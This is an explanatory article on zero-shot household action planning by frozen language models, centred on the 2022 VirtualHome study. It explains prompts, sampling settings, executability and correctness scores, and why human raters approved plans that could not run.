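# Zero-shot action planning by frozen language models, and why the plans often fail to execute

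## Frozen language models, action plans and the simulated household

Zero-shot action planning uses a pretrained language model, with no further training, to turn a short task description into a list of steps for a robot or simulated character to carry out. Given "make breakfast", the model might write steps for opening the fridge, taking out the milk and closing the fridge. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested the method in a simulated household and found that large models' plans often read well, but most could not be executed.

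The *high-level goal* is the task name alone, without instructions. The *action plan* is the ordered list of steps meant to achieve that goal.

### Pretrained and frozen models

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pretraining, developers run the network on a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its next-token predictions. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Huang and colleagues used, has 175 billion weights. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), its training text came to 300 billion tokens. Nobody programmed household procedures into it, so whatever it can produce about milk and fridges comes from that text.

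Researchers usually adapted such a model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task and so changing its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, states that this typically takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples for each new task. A *frozen* model is not fine-tuned. Its weights stay as they were after pretraining, and a user can change its behaviour only through the input text, or prompt, and the settings for picking tokens.

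If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a capable model will probably continue with the French for that word. Brown and colleagues called this *in-context learning*, although it does not change the model's weights, so nothing carries over to the next prompt. They left open whether the model works out a new task from the examples or only recognises a pattern that it met in training. Huang and colleagues wanted to find out whether the weights already contain, from training, the knowledge that a household plan requires, which the prompt would then draw out.

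### Why a prompt with an example still counts as zero-shot

Brown and colleagues classified prompts by how many worked examples they contain. A few-shot prompt has several, typically 10 to 100, a one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no examples. By this definition, the 2022 planning prompt is one-shot, because it gives a complete plan for one household task before naming the task to be planned.

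The title of the 2022 paper uses "zero-shot", a term Brown and colleagues had already described as ambiguous, in a looser sense to mean that the model is not trained on the task. The example in the prompt also comes from a different task. A prompt might contain a ten-step plan for "Use computer" and then the heading "Give milk to cat". The example contains nothing about cats or milk, but the model can pick up the layout, the short numbered steps and stock phrases such as "Walk to" and "Find" from it.

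Huang and colleagues drew examples from 204 tasks and tested on 88 others, but they separated the tasks by name, and some names are similar. One of their three fixed examples is "Read book", and "Read" is a test task. The GPT-3 plan they print for "Read" matches the "Read book" example step for step. Copying the example is enough for a task like that, so "Give milk to cat" is a better test of what the model learned in training.

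### Preconditions, effects and the two ways to judge a plan

Whether a step can run depends on the state of the environment at that moment. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, a benchmark for language models that control simulated agents, write a state as a pair, s = ⟨U, F⟩. U is the set of objects and F is a set of true-or-false features, such as whether the fridge is open or whether the milk is on the table. An action consists of a name and the objects that it applies to, as in "open fridge". Its *preconditions* are the features that must hold before it can run, and its *effects* are the features that it changes. If M stands for the rules of the environment, then each action a turns one state into the next:

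s₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a character has to fetch milk from a closed fridge across the kitchen. "Walk to fridge" puts the character next to the fridge. "Open fridge" has two preconditions, that the character is next to the fridge and the fridge is closed, and its effect is that the fridge is open. "Grab milk" requires the fridge to be open, and its effect is that the character holds the milk. The first two steps each supply a precondition for a later step. Without "open fridge", the plan fails at "grab milk", although a person would have no trouble following "walk to the fridge and grab the milk". *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) cites opening a container as a typical precondition that people take for granted but a simulated agent needs spelled out.

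An *admissible action* is any combination of action and object that the environment recognises. "Grab milk" is admissible even when the fridge is shut, although it cannot run until the fridge is open. "Fetch the milk, would you" is never admissible because the environment has no such command.

Plans have two separate measures, executability and correctness. *Executability* is whether a plan can run from beginning to end, which requires that the software can parse every step and that each step's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it. *Correctness* is whether the plan would achieve the goal. Huang and colleagues give two extreme examples. A program that makes a character wander around the house is highly executable but accomplishes almost nothing. Ordinary written instructions from a person are probably correct, but the software cannot run them at all.

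Software can check whether a plan is executable, but correctness is harder to check because many household goals have no agreed final state. Two test tasks from 2022, "Entertain" and "Decorate it", don't specify what should be true of the house afterward, so Huang and colleagues asked human raters whether the steps would complete the task. Li and colleagues wrote goals as formulas over states and actions, which lets a program check both executability and correctness. Xu and colleagues tested small open models on Li and colleagues' benchmark. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced plans that ran without failure in 37.4% of 338 cases and reached the goal in 32.5%, so about one in eight runnable plans did not reach the goal.

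Planning methods also differ in when they choose the steps. In *open-loop* planning, the model writes the entire plan before execution begins and receives no feedback. In *closed-loop* planning, it chooses or revises steps based on what happens during execution. For example, if somebody has left the milk on the table, a character following an open-loop plan still goes to the fridge, where "grab milk" fails, whereas a closed-loop planner could then look elsewhere.

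The 2022 experiment was open-loop. The model received no description of the rooms, and Huang and colleagues counted only one plan per task because they regarded repeated attempts as a way to extract privileged information about the environment. They also assumed that a plan refers to only one object of each kind, which rules out tasks such as stacking two plates beside a cup.

### VirtualHome and ActivityPrograms

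*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a household simulator of the same name for studying everyday activities. Puig and colleagues wanted descriptions of those activities that a robot could follow, but ordinary language leaves out too many steps. A person explaining how to watch television will mention switching it on and watching from the sofa, but will probably skip picking up the remote control and sitting down. They therefore represented each activity as a program, a sequence of steps in a fixed notation, with an action in square brackets followed by the objects involved.

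Huang and colleagues give the program below for the task "Relax on sofa". Each step also appears in the plain English they used for language models.

| Program step | Plain-English form |
|---|---|
| `[WALK] <living_room> (1)` | walk to living room |
| `[WALK] <television> (1)` | walk to television |
| `[FIND] <television> (1)` | find television |
| `[FIND] <sofa> (1)` | find sofa |
| `[SIT] <sofa> (1)` | sit on sofa |
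| `[TURNTO] <television> (1)` | turn to television |
| `[WATCH] <television> (1)` | watch television |

The number in round brackets identifies a particular object. According to VirtualHome's documentation, a program with the steps "walk to glass 1" and "grab glass 1" must use the same glass for both, even if the kitchen has three. No step in the program above switches the television on. Either it was already on or the person who wrote the program forgot to include that step.

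Huang and colleagues used 42 atomic actions, the basic commands from which all programs are built. Most, such as "open", "grab", "wash" and "switch on", take one object. "Pour" and "put in" take two, and "sleep" and "stand up" take none. Because language models handle English better than this notation, they wrote a fixed English template for every action and converted the finished plan back into program form. A step must match its template to be converted, so "I first walk to the bedroom" fails where "Walk to bedroom" works.

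VirtualHome has seven scenes, each a furnished home. The software stores each scene as a graph, with a node for every object and links for the relations between objects, such as a cup standing on a table. *TESS* (2026) describes VirtualHome as a popular testbed for this kind of planning and gives two ways to run a program in it. One uses the Unity game engine and shows the character moving through the rooms. The other has no graphics and only updates the graph, so opening a fridge changes its node from closed to open. The graph version leaves out much of the physical detail.

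The tasks come from ActivityPrograms, a dataset that Puig and colleagues crowdsourced. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each thought of a household activity, named it and described it in words. Other workers turned the descriptions into programs by joining blocks in an interface adapted from Scratch, a system for teaching children to code. Puig and colleagues removed programs that needed actions missing from the menu, which left 1,257, and then commissioned another 1,564. The resulting 2,821 programs average 11.6 steps, and Huang and colleagues counted 292 distinct task names among them. Some names still contain errors, including "Tale off shoes" and "Try yourself off" in the test tasks.

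These human-written plans are the usual point of comparison for a model's plans, but some are incomplete. Workers who inspected 100 of them for Puig and colleagues judged 64% complete, with minor steps missing from 28% and crucial steps missing from 8%. People also write different plans for the same task. For "Make coffee", the longest sequence of steps that two plans shared, in the same order, averaged about a quarter of the length of the longer plan. For "Clean", the figure was 4%. A model's plan can therefore differ greatly from the human version and still be a sensible way to do the task.

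Nearly all the tasks can be done in the simulator. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) reports that 285 of the 292 have plans and environments that execute without error. But the starting scene is partly arranged to make this happen. According to VirtualHome's documentation, software works out what each program needs at the outset and sets up the scene to match. For example, if a program begins by opening the fridge, the fridge starts closed. An error-free run therefore shows only that the plan works in a suitable house.

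### The level of the steps

The plans are mid-level, so a step such as "grab cup" doesn't specify where to put the fingers or how hard to grip. Huang and colleagues assume that a separate low-level controller handles these details, and they expect that teaching a language model to do so would probably require fine-tuning on data from the particular environment. In the Unity version of VirtualHome, the game engine finds a path around the furniture, and an animation package moves the character's arm to the cup. Plans fail to execute there because of how a step is worded, where it comes in the sequence, or what the plan left out, not because of physical errors such as dropping the cup.

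### Planning before language models

For decades, planning programs relied on handwritten rules. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971, took a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and searched for a sequence of actions that led from the starting state to the goal. PDDL, a formal notation for such problems, followed in 1998. Such a planner will not produce a plan that takes milk from a closed fridge, provided the relevant rule is correct. But somebody must write every rule and restate "make breakfast" as a precise condition on the final state. The approach still works in the simulated household. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics*, a 2025 paper, builds a set of planning rules from VirtualHome's documentation and uses them there.

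The alternative was to train a model on demonstrations. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper from around the same time as the zero-shot study, fine-tuned GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, to choose actions in VirtualHome using a list of the objects currently in view. Puig and colleagues had earlier trained a network from scratch to translate written descriptions into programs. When they rewarded it for matching the program paired with each description, the share of its programs that would run fell slightly, from 38.6% to 35.5%. With an extra reward for programs that ran, the share rose to 39.8%. These figures come from simplified activities, for which software generated the programs using only the 12 actions then animated in the simulator, and people wrote the descriptions afterwards. Even so, the network needed thousands of training programs and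 a description of what to do, whereas Huang and colleagues gave a frozen model the name of the task and one example.

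## How one example turns a goal into a list of steps

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 only continues text. Given the input "Browse internet" alone, it might continue with another item from a phone menu or the start of an advertisement, since either could follow those words on a web page. Huang and colleagues put one finished plan before the new task name, which made another plan the likely continuation.

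### The prompt

With VirtualHome's "Relax on sofa" program as the example, a complete prompt for "Browse internet" looks like this:

```
Task: Relax on sofa
Step 1: Walk to living room
Step 2: Walk to television
Step 3: Find television
Step 4: Find sofa
Step 5: Sit on sofa
Step 6: Turn to television
Step 7: Watch television

Task: Browse internet
```

The prompt shows one task name with numbered steps under it, then ends with a second task name. The most probable continuation is therefore "Step 1:" and a short command, even though the prompt contains no request for a plan. Each step influences the later ones, so a plan that begins with walking to the home office is more likely to mention a desk or a computer in the steps that follow. Software has to cut the text off where the plan ends, because the model could otherwise go on to make up another task.

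The choice of example affects the result. Huang and colleagues tried three fixed examples, "Use computer", "Relax on sofa" and "Read book". Their full method instead picks the example whose task name is most similar to the new task's name.

### Drawing a plan from the model

Huang and colleagues chose each next token at random, favoring more probable ones, and used two settings to control the selection. Always choosing the most probable token would have produced the same plan every time.

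*Temperature* changes how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T its probability becomes

pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely words. Suppose the plan so far ends in "Walk to" and only four words can follow. The probabilities here are invented.

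| Next word | Model's probability | At temperature 0.6 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 50% | 63.2% | 99.4% |
| bedroom | 30% | 27.0% | 0.6% |
| kitchen | 15% | 8.5% | under 0.01% |
| roof | 5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

*Nucleus sampling* removes the unlikely tokens. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top down until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 100%. With a total of 90% and a temperature of 0.6, "office" and "bedroom" together reach 90.2%, so the other two words drop out, leaving "office" at 70% and "bedroom" at 30%. Rare words matter because a plan has many positions where one could appear. If there is a 1.4% chance of an absurd word at each of 50 positions, about half of all plans will contain at least one.

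Huang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and drew k complete plans per task, where k was either one or ten. At a temperature of 0.1, ten plans will often be nearly the same, so a larger k is mainly useful at the higher temperatures.

### Choosing one plan without trying it

When k is ten, something has to pick one plan out of the ten. Huang and colleagues used the model's own probabilities. If plan Xᵢ has nᵢ tokens, xᵢ,₁ to xᵢ,ₙᵢ, and p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to a token given everything before it, the chosen plan is

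X* = argmax over Xᵢ of (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ log p_θ(xᵢ,ⱼ | xᵢ,₍<ⱼ₎)

The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities of a plan's tokens, and the plan with the highest average is selected. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so the highest average is the one closest to zero.

Here are two invented candidates for "Browse internet", with each word counted as one token and the step labels left out.

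| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Browse internet | Walk to computer, switch on computer |
| Token probabilities | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Sum of log probabilities | −2.30 | −2.74 |
| Number of tokens | 2 | 6 |
| Mean log probability | −1.15 | −0.46 |

Candidate A has the higher total probability, but only because it is shorter. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so ranking by total probability would favour plans that leave out steps. Taking the mean over tokens corrects for length, and candidate B then ranks higher.

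A high mean shows that the text is typical of what follows such a prompt, not that the plan is good. A plan that copies the example could score very well, since language models tend to give high probability to text that has already appeared in the input. The formula also contains no information about the house, so a plan that takes out the milk without first opening the fridge might have a higher mean than an otherwise identical plan that includes that step.

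Researchers who generate computer programs with language models often have a better way to choose one. They run many candidates on a set of tests and keep one that passes. Huang and colleagues could have run all ten plans in VirtualHome, but they allowed only one plan per task. Running more would reveal facts about the house that the model was not given. If "grab milk" fails and the same plan with "open fridge" added succeeds, the experimenter has learned that the fridge was closed. Extra attempts would also raise the score by luck. If one plan in ten runs and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one runs, although the model is no better at planning. A household robot may not get ten attempts either, because a failed one can spill the milk.

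### Three plans for "Browse internet"

The appendix to the 2022 paper includes a human plan, a GPT-3 plan and a translated GPT-3 plan for "Browse internet". The plans differ in who or what wrote the steps and in which words the steps can use.

| Plan | Origin of the steps | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A worker joined ready-made blocks in VirtualHome's interface | Only the commands on the menu |
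| GPT-3 | The model continued the prompt | Any words |
| Translated GPT-3 | Software replaced each step from GPT-3 with the permitted action closest in meaning | Only commands that VirtualHome recognises |

VirtualHome has no command for browsing. Its scene graph records whether a computer is on or off, but not which page is on the screen, so a plan in its vocabulary is limited to physical actions such as switching on the computer and typing on the keyboard. When GPT-3 writes freely, it can produce a step like "Open a web browser", which a person would understand but translation would have to replace. A rater who compares GPT-3's plan with the human one can judge whether GPT-3 can describe how people do the activity. The differences between GPT-3's plan and the translated one come from the translation.

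The example also affects how much the "Browse internet" task reveals about the model. If the prompt contains the plan for "Use computer", the model needs to change very little, whereas with "Relax on sofa" it has to add a computer that the example doesn't mention.

### What comes from the example and what comes from pretraining

The example in the prompt above supplies the layout, the typical verbs and the level of detail. For instance, "Find sofa" has its own line before "Sit on sofa". The example does not mention the internet, so if the model continues with a computer and a keyboard, their link to the internet must come from pretraining, as must the knowledge that people switch a computer on before they type.

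Smaller models in the 2022 experiment, such as GPT-2, tended to repeat the example's steps under the new task name, following the format but adding little of their own. These copied steps can still run in the simulator because they come from a working human program, so a small model can score well on executability even when its plans don't suit the new task.

GPT-3 did this too, though less often. Its plans for "Pick up toys" and "Decorate it" include steps from the example. The appendix also contains plans for "Walk to room" and "Tale off shoes" that, like the one for "Read", match the "Read book" example. The example may have had more influence on these two plans because "Walk to room" doesn't specify a room and "Tale off shoes" is misspelled. For most tasks, the example contains no steps that would complete the goal, so copying can't explain the plans that people judged sensible. But a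 single step such as "Walk to home office" could have come from the example or from what the model learned in training, and the finished plan doesn't show which.

Research on other tasks from the same year suggests that examples mostly convey form. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 worked examples in the prompt. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones from the same set of options, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The models they examined more closely did better with examples whose answers were all wrong than with no examples. Changing the form of the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered some models' scores by up to 16 points, and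 replacing the answer options with random English words lowered scores by up to 16 points when the model had to generate the answer.

So those models could already match questions to answers, and the examples mainly showed what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from. This fits the idea that GPT-3 already has the knowledge about computers and needs only the layout. However, a classification answer is usually one of a few labels, whereas a plan has many tokens in an order that matters, so an example plan contains much more to copy.

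*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a less favourable result from AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks in which a model types commands such as "go to cabinet 3" and reads the outcome before typing the next one. With ReAct, the model also writes short remarks between commands about what to do next. The standard ReAct prompt for AlfWorld contains two solved examples of the same type of task as the new one, such as heating an object or putting an object somewhere. Verma and colleagues swapped one or both for examples of another type and measured how often the models completed the task.

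| Model | Both examples of the same type | One of another type | Both of another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% |

The last column is closest to the 2022 prompt, in which the example normally shows a different task. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 games for each prompt, so small differences in their rows mean little. But all four models did far worse with two examples of another type. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly retrieving and adapting what the examples contained.

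Missing commands could account for some of the drop, since an example about putting a bottle on a shelf never shows the command for heating something. But GPT-3.5-Instruct also failed when the examples contained more than the new task required. A heating task in AlfWorld includes picking up an object and putting it somewhere, yet the model's success at just putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0% with heating examples. When the examples showed how to put down one object and the new task was to put down two, success fell from 52% to 9%.

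The game is stricter than the 2022 test of correctness, in which human raters only had to judge a plan correct. It also requires a long series of exact commands, so a model can have the right general plan and still lose. Even so, these models, which were newer than GPT-3, apparently took part of the procedure from the examples as well as the format. The best evidence for household knowledge in the weights is therefore a sensible plan for a task that has little in common with the example.

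### When the prompt also explains how to do the task

Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model needs much less household knowledge, because each task name comes with written instructions. In the prompt they print, the "Read book" example describes going to the home office, turning on the light, taking a book and sitting down to read, and then gives the plan. The new task, "Find dictionary", comes with a description of searching a bookshelf. The model has to break this description into steps and fill in small actions that the description leaves out, but it no longer has to work out how a person would find a dictionary.

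They compared the resulting plans with human-written programs by their longest shared sequence of steps. Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on program code, scored 32.87% after software translated its steps into permitted actions. Puig and colleagues' LSTM, an older type of network that they had trained to translate descriptions into programs, scored 34.00%.

Huang and colleagues took the LSTM's figure from the earlier paper and offered it only as a rough reference, because the two models were probably tested on different tasks. A gap of about one point cannot establish which is better, but it does show that a frozen model with one example came close to a network trained on many, at least when somebody had already explained the task. The low percentages do not by themselves mean the plans are poor, since two people's plans for the same task can have even less in common.

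### Prompts for current models

Developers now usually train a model further on requests and good responses before they release it. This *instruction tuning* changes the weights, but it happens once and covers a wide range of tasks, so a household planner can still use the released model frozen. Such a model will respond to "List the steps for browsing the internet" with a list of steps, even without an example in the prompt.

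On mathematics problems, worked examples help strong recent models less than they helped older ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without worked solutions on two standard test sets. Once a scoring error was corrected, strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions generally did at least as well without examples. The examples had seemed to help because the scoring software took the last number in a response as the answer, while models without examples often put the answer in a box, as instructed, and then kept writing. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" also made little difference to the strong models. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained clearly from worked solutions, which fits the earlier household results. The study did not include planning, where a model may also have to learn an unfamiliar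 set of commands.

Planning prompts have changed in the same direction. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, gives the model the goal, a full list of objects and actions, and a set of written rules. One rule is that the agent can hold only one object at a time, and another defines the notation for a step. The only example is a four-line fragment, marked as an illustration, in which the agent takes a bowl from a cabinet and puts it on the counter. It shows what a step looks like but nothing about cooking.

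*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes VirtualHome among its test environments, and its printed prompt for writing actions directly has no worked example. The model gets a list of 12 supported actions and has to work out the goal from a person's request and a description of the scene. In one test, somebody on the office couch asked for bread from the dining area. GPT-4o wrote "bread_id" where the simulator required the bread's number, so the plan could not run. A worked example might have prevented that mistake by showing a number in that position. GPT-5 used the correct numbers and opened the freezer before trying to take the bread from it.

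Like many current models, GPT-5 can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In 2022, GPT-3 had to start with the first step and generate the rest from there. A reasoning model can draft a plan and add a missing step, such as opening the freezer that holds the bread, before it writes the final list. Users can often set how much it reasons. GPT-5 ran at medium effort in the TaskGround test, while Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at low effort in their basic test and switched off the reasoning mode for Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3.5. Their basic test results therefore do not show the most that these models can do.

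Both benchmarks also largely remove random sampling. Where a model allows it, they set the temperature to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. The model writes only one plan per task, with no other samples to rank.

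## Measuring how good a plan sounds and whether it runs

Each model wrote one plan for each of the 88 test tasks. Huang and colleagues tried to run the plans in the simulator, had ten people judge whether the plans would complete the tasks, and used a program to measure how closely the plans matched ones that people had written for the same tasks. The largest model ranked first with the human raters but last in the simulator.

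### The scoring protocol

The simulator runs every plan in all seven homes, so a set of 88 plans gives 616 runs. The executability score is the percentage of runs that succeed, and a single bad step fails the whole run.

Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged correctness through a questionnaire that mixed the models' plans with human ones in random order, without knowing where each plan came from. For each plan, they answered yes or no to whether its steps would complete the task. The score is the share of yes answers across all tasks and raters, so 70% could mean that all ten raters said yes to 70% of the plans and no to the rest, or that each plan got a yes from seven of the ten.

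Huang and colleagues also tried many combinations of sampling settings. For each model, they kept the run with the best combined score for executability and similarity to human plans, without considering correctness. The low executability scores below therefore come from settings chosen partly for high executability.

### Longest common subsequence

The similarity score, which Puig and colleagues had used in 2018 to compare household programs, is based on the *longest common subsequence* (LCS). This is the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with or without other steps in between. If L(A, B) is its length and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two plans, then

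similarity(A, B) = L(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

Here are the human plan and GPT-3's untranslated plan for "Browse internet".

| Step | Human plan | GPT-3's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk to home office | Walk to home office |
| 2 | Walk to chair | Walk to computer |
| 3 | Find chair | Find computer |
| 4 | Sit on chair | Grab computer |
| 5 | Find computer | Find chair |
| 6 | Switch on computer | Sit on chair |
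| 7 | Turn to computer | Browse internet |
| 8 | Look at computer | |
| 9 | Find keyboard | |
| 10 | Type on keyboard | |

The plans have four steps in common, but "Find computer" comes after the two chair steps in the human plan and before them in GPT-3's, so no common subsequence can include all four. The longest common subsequence is "Walk to home office", "Find chair", "Sit on chair". Dividing its three steps by the ten in the longer plan gives a similarity of 30%.

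A score of 100% is not a realistic target, because people write different programs for the same task. When Huang and colleagues compared such programs, the highest similarity they found was 48.9%, so GPT-3's average of 17.82% is better compared with that figure. Puig and colleagues examined four activities, and even for the most uniform, "Watch TV", two people's programs were only 40% similar on average.

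If a task has several human programs, the model's plan is scored against the closest match, but most tasks have just one, and it can be unusual. The human plan for "Entertain" involves finding cheese in the home office, sitting on a couch and drinking from a wine glass. GPT-3's plan is to go to the living room, pick up a remote and sit on a chair. The two share no steps, so GPT-3 scores zero, although its plan is arguably more typical. Huang and colleagues used the measure only as a rough substitute for human ratings where collecting them would have taken too much work.

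### Results for untranslated plans

The table gives the scores for plans in the models' own words, before any software replaced their steps with permitted actions. GPT-Neo is an openly available model of the same general kind as GPT-3. The figure after each model's name is its number of weights, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Source of plans | Executability | LCS similarity | Correctness (standard error) | Average steps |
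|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 117M | 18.66% | 3.19% | 15.81% (4.90) | – |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 39.40% | 7.78% | 29.25% (5.28) | 4.24 |
| Codex 2.5B | 17.62% | 15.57% | 63.08% (7.12) | – |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 29.92% | 11.52% | 65.29% (9.08) | – |
| Codex 12B | 18.07% | 16.97% | 64.87% (5.41) | 7.22 |
| GPT-3 13B | 25.87% | 13.40% | 49.44% (8.14) | – |
| GPT-3 175B | 7.79% | 17.82% | 77.86% (6.42) | 9.72 |
| People | 100% | – | 70.05% (5.44) | 9.66 |

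GPT-3 175B has the highest correctness of any source, including people, but the lowest executability. Its executability of 7.79% is equivalent to about 48 successful runs out of 616. The introduction to the 2022 paper gives 18% as the baseline for its executability improvements, but that figure is for Codex 12B.

Within the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, raters found the larger model's plans convincing much more often. But GPT-Neo did better than a GPT-3 model with almost five times as many weights, so size is not the only factor.

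Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on human-written programs for other tasks. Its executability rose from 25.87% to 66.07% and its correctness from 49.44% to 64.92%. Fine-tuning shows a model which commands the simulator accepts and how small each step has to be. Executability rose more than correctness, which suggests that many of the original failures came from not knowing those conventions rather than from not knowing how people do housework.

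### Why the smaller models' plans ran more often

GPT-2 1.5B's plans ran five times as often as GPT-3's, but fewer than a third of their ratings were favourable. Most of the GPT-2 plans that ran repeated the example from the prompt. Their low LCS similarity is consistent with this, since a copy of "Use computer" has little in common with a human plan for washing dishes.

GPT-2's plans were also short, averaging 4.24 steps against 9.72 for GPT-3, and every extra step is another chance to fail. If each step runs with the same probability p, independently of the others, a plan of n steps runs with probability pⁿ. Solving for p using the average lengths gives about 80% for GPT-2 1.5B, 79% for Codex 12B and 77% for GPT-3 175B. At GPT-2's rate per step, plans as long as GPT-3's would run only about 12% of the time.

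This calculation is rough, because steps depend on one another and a copied plan tends to run or fail as a whole. But it shows that length alone could account for most of the gap, so the executability column doesn't rank the models by how well they understand a household.

A long plan can still run. The human plans were about as long as GPT-3's, and all of them ran because workers had built them from blocks that the simulator recognises.

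### Did GPT-3 match people?

Huang and colleagues report that plans from GPT-3, the largest model, beat human plans on correctness by 7.8 percentage points. The standard errors are 6.4 points for GPT-3 and 5.4 for the human plans. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.4 points, which is larger than the difference. The same raters probably judged both sets, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise, but ten raters are too few to establish a difference of this size.

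People writing plans were also limited to VirtualHome's commands, while GPT-3 could write anything. VirtualHome has no "draw" action, for example, so in the human plan for "Draw picture", the character sits at a desk, takes out a check (presumably the nearest thing to paper), picks up a pencil and closes the desk without drawing anything. GPT-3's plan collects pencils and ends with "Draw picture". A rater could easily prefer GPT-3's plan, although its last step only repeats the task's name.

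GPT-3 often restated the task in its plans, including as the final step of at least ten sample plans in the paper's appendix. The questionnaire included a warning to raters that restating a task does not complete it, but a restatement is harder to spot after six ordinary steps. In the plan for "Vacuum", the character grabs the vacuum cleaner, finds a chair, sits on it and then vacuums.

Once software limited GPT-3 to the same commands as people, its correctness fell to 66.13%, slightly below the human score. A fairer test of the original claim would let people write freely too. In *PLASMA*, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on 250 everyday goals outside the simulator. Raters scored plans from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and human plans averaged 4.57. Davinci, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights, averaged 4.84 without examples and 4.90 with five.

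A large model's plans can look as good as people's or better, but in both studies people judged the plans by reading them.

### Counting only plans that pass both tests

Separate averages may not show how many plans both run and convince the raters. If half of a model's plans run and only the other half convince the raters, the model scores 50% on both measures without producing a plan that does both. Huang and colleagues therefore also counted the plans that ran and that at least seven out of ten raters approved.

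Human plans scored 65.91% on this joint measure, or 58 of the 88. All 88 ran, so the other 30 failed only because too few raters approved them. If the seven homes count in the same way as before, GPT-3's untranslated plans cannot score above 7.79%, whatever their ratings. GPT-2's plans ran more often but were mostly incorrect. Huang and colleagues found that the joint score rose only slowly with model size.

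The joint measure is the hardest of the 2022 scores to pass by accident, because a plan must both win the raters' approval and run in the simulator. Well-worded plans that don't run will fail, as will copied examples if the raters notice the copying. Half of the measure still depends on the raters, so the joint score will be too high if they approve plans too readily.

### Why raters approve plans that cannot run

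Raters answered a questionnaire on whether the task could be completed "in any reasonable scenario" with the steps provided. They were told that there were no correct answers and to go by their first intuition. A person reading "walk to fridge, grab milk" can easily imagine that the fridge is already open, or fill in the missing step of opening it, so "yes" is a fair answer to the question as worded.

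Quick reading can also miss errors that have nothing to do with the simulator. GPT-3's plan for "Put away groceries" has 14 steps:

- The character opens the refrigerator, takes out milk and eggs, and closes it.
- It puts the milk and eggs on the counter and then away in a cabinet.
- It returns to the refrigerator, grabs orange juice and bread without reopening the door, and closes the door again.

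Each step looks like part of putting away groceries, but a character who follows the plan literally leaves the milk in a cabinet and ends up still holding the orange juice.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that raters gave some of the smaller models' plans higher correctness scores than they deserved. These plans left out obvious actions or merely reworded the task, such as a plan for "Go to sleep" whose only step was "Go to bed". Raters sometimes marked them correct, probably because they overlooked the missing actions.

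Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, criticised this kind of test more broadly. When the prompt does not specify which actions are available, the plan does not have to run on any particular system, and people tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt. They also distinguished between knowing which actions a task involves and arranging them so that each one is possible when its turn comes. Language models learn a great deal from their training text about which actions tasks involve. A reader who recognises the right actions may not check whether they can be carried out in the order given.

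### A second group of raters

Brahman and colleagues repeated part of the 2022 evaluation to compare their own, smaller planning model with GPT-3. They used the same 88 tasks and Huang and colleagues' full method, including translation into permitted actions. Their raters judged GPT-3's plans much more harshly than the original raters had.

| Correctness | Huang and colleagues | Brahman and colleagues |
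|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 66.13% | 18.33% |
| People | 70.05% | 66.66% |

The human score barely changed, so the second group was not stricter about everything. The new GPT-3 plans also ran more often, with an executability of 77.17%, compared with 73.05% in the original experiment.

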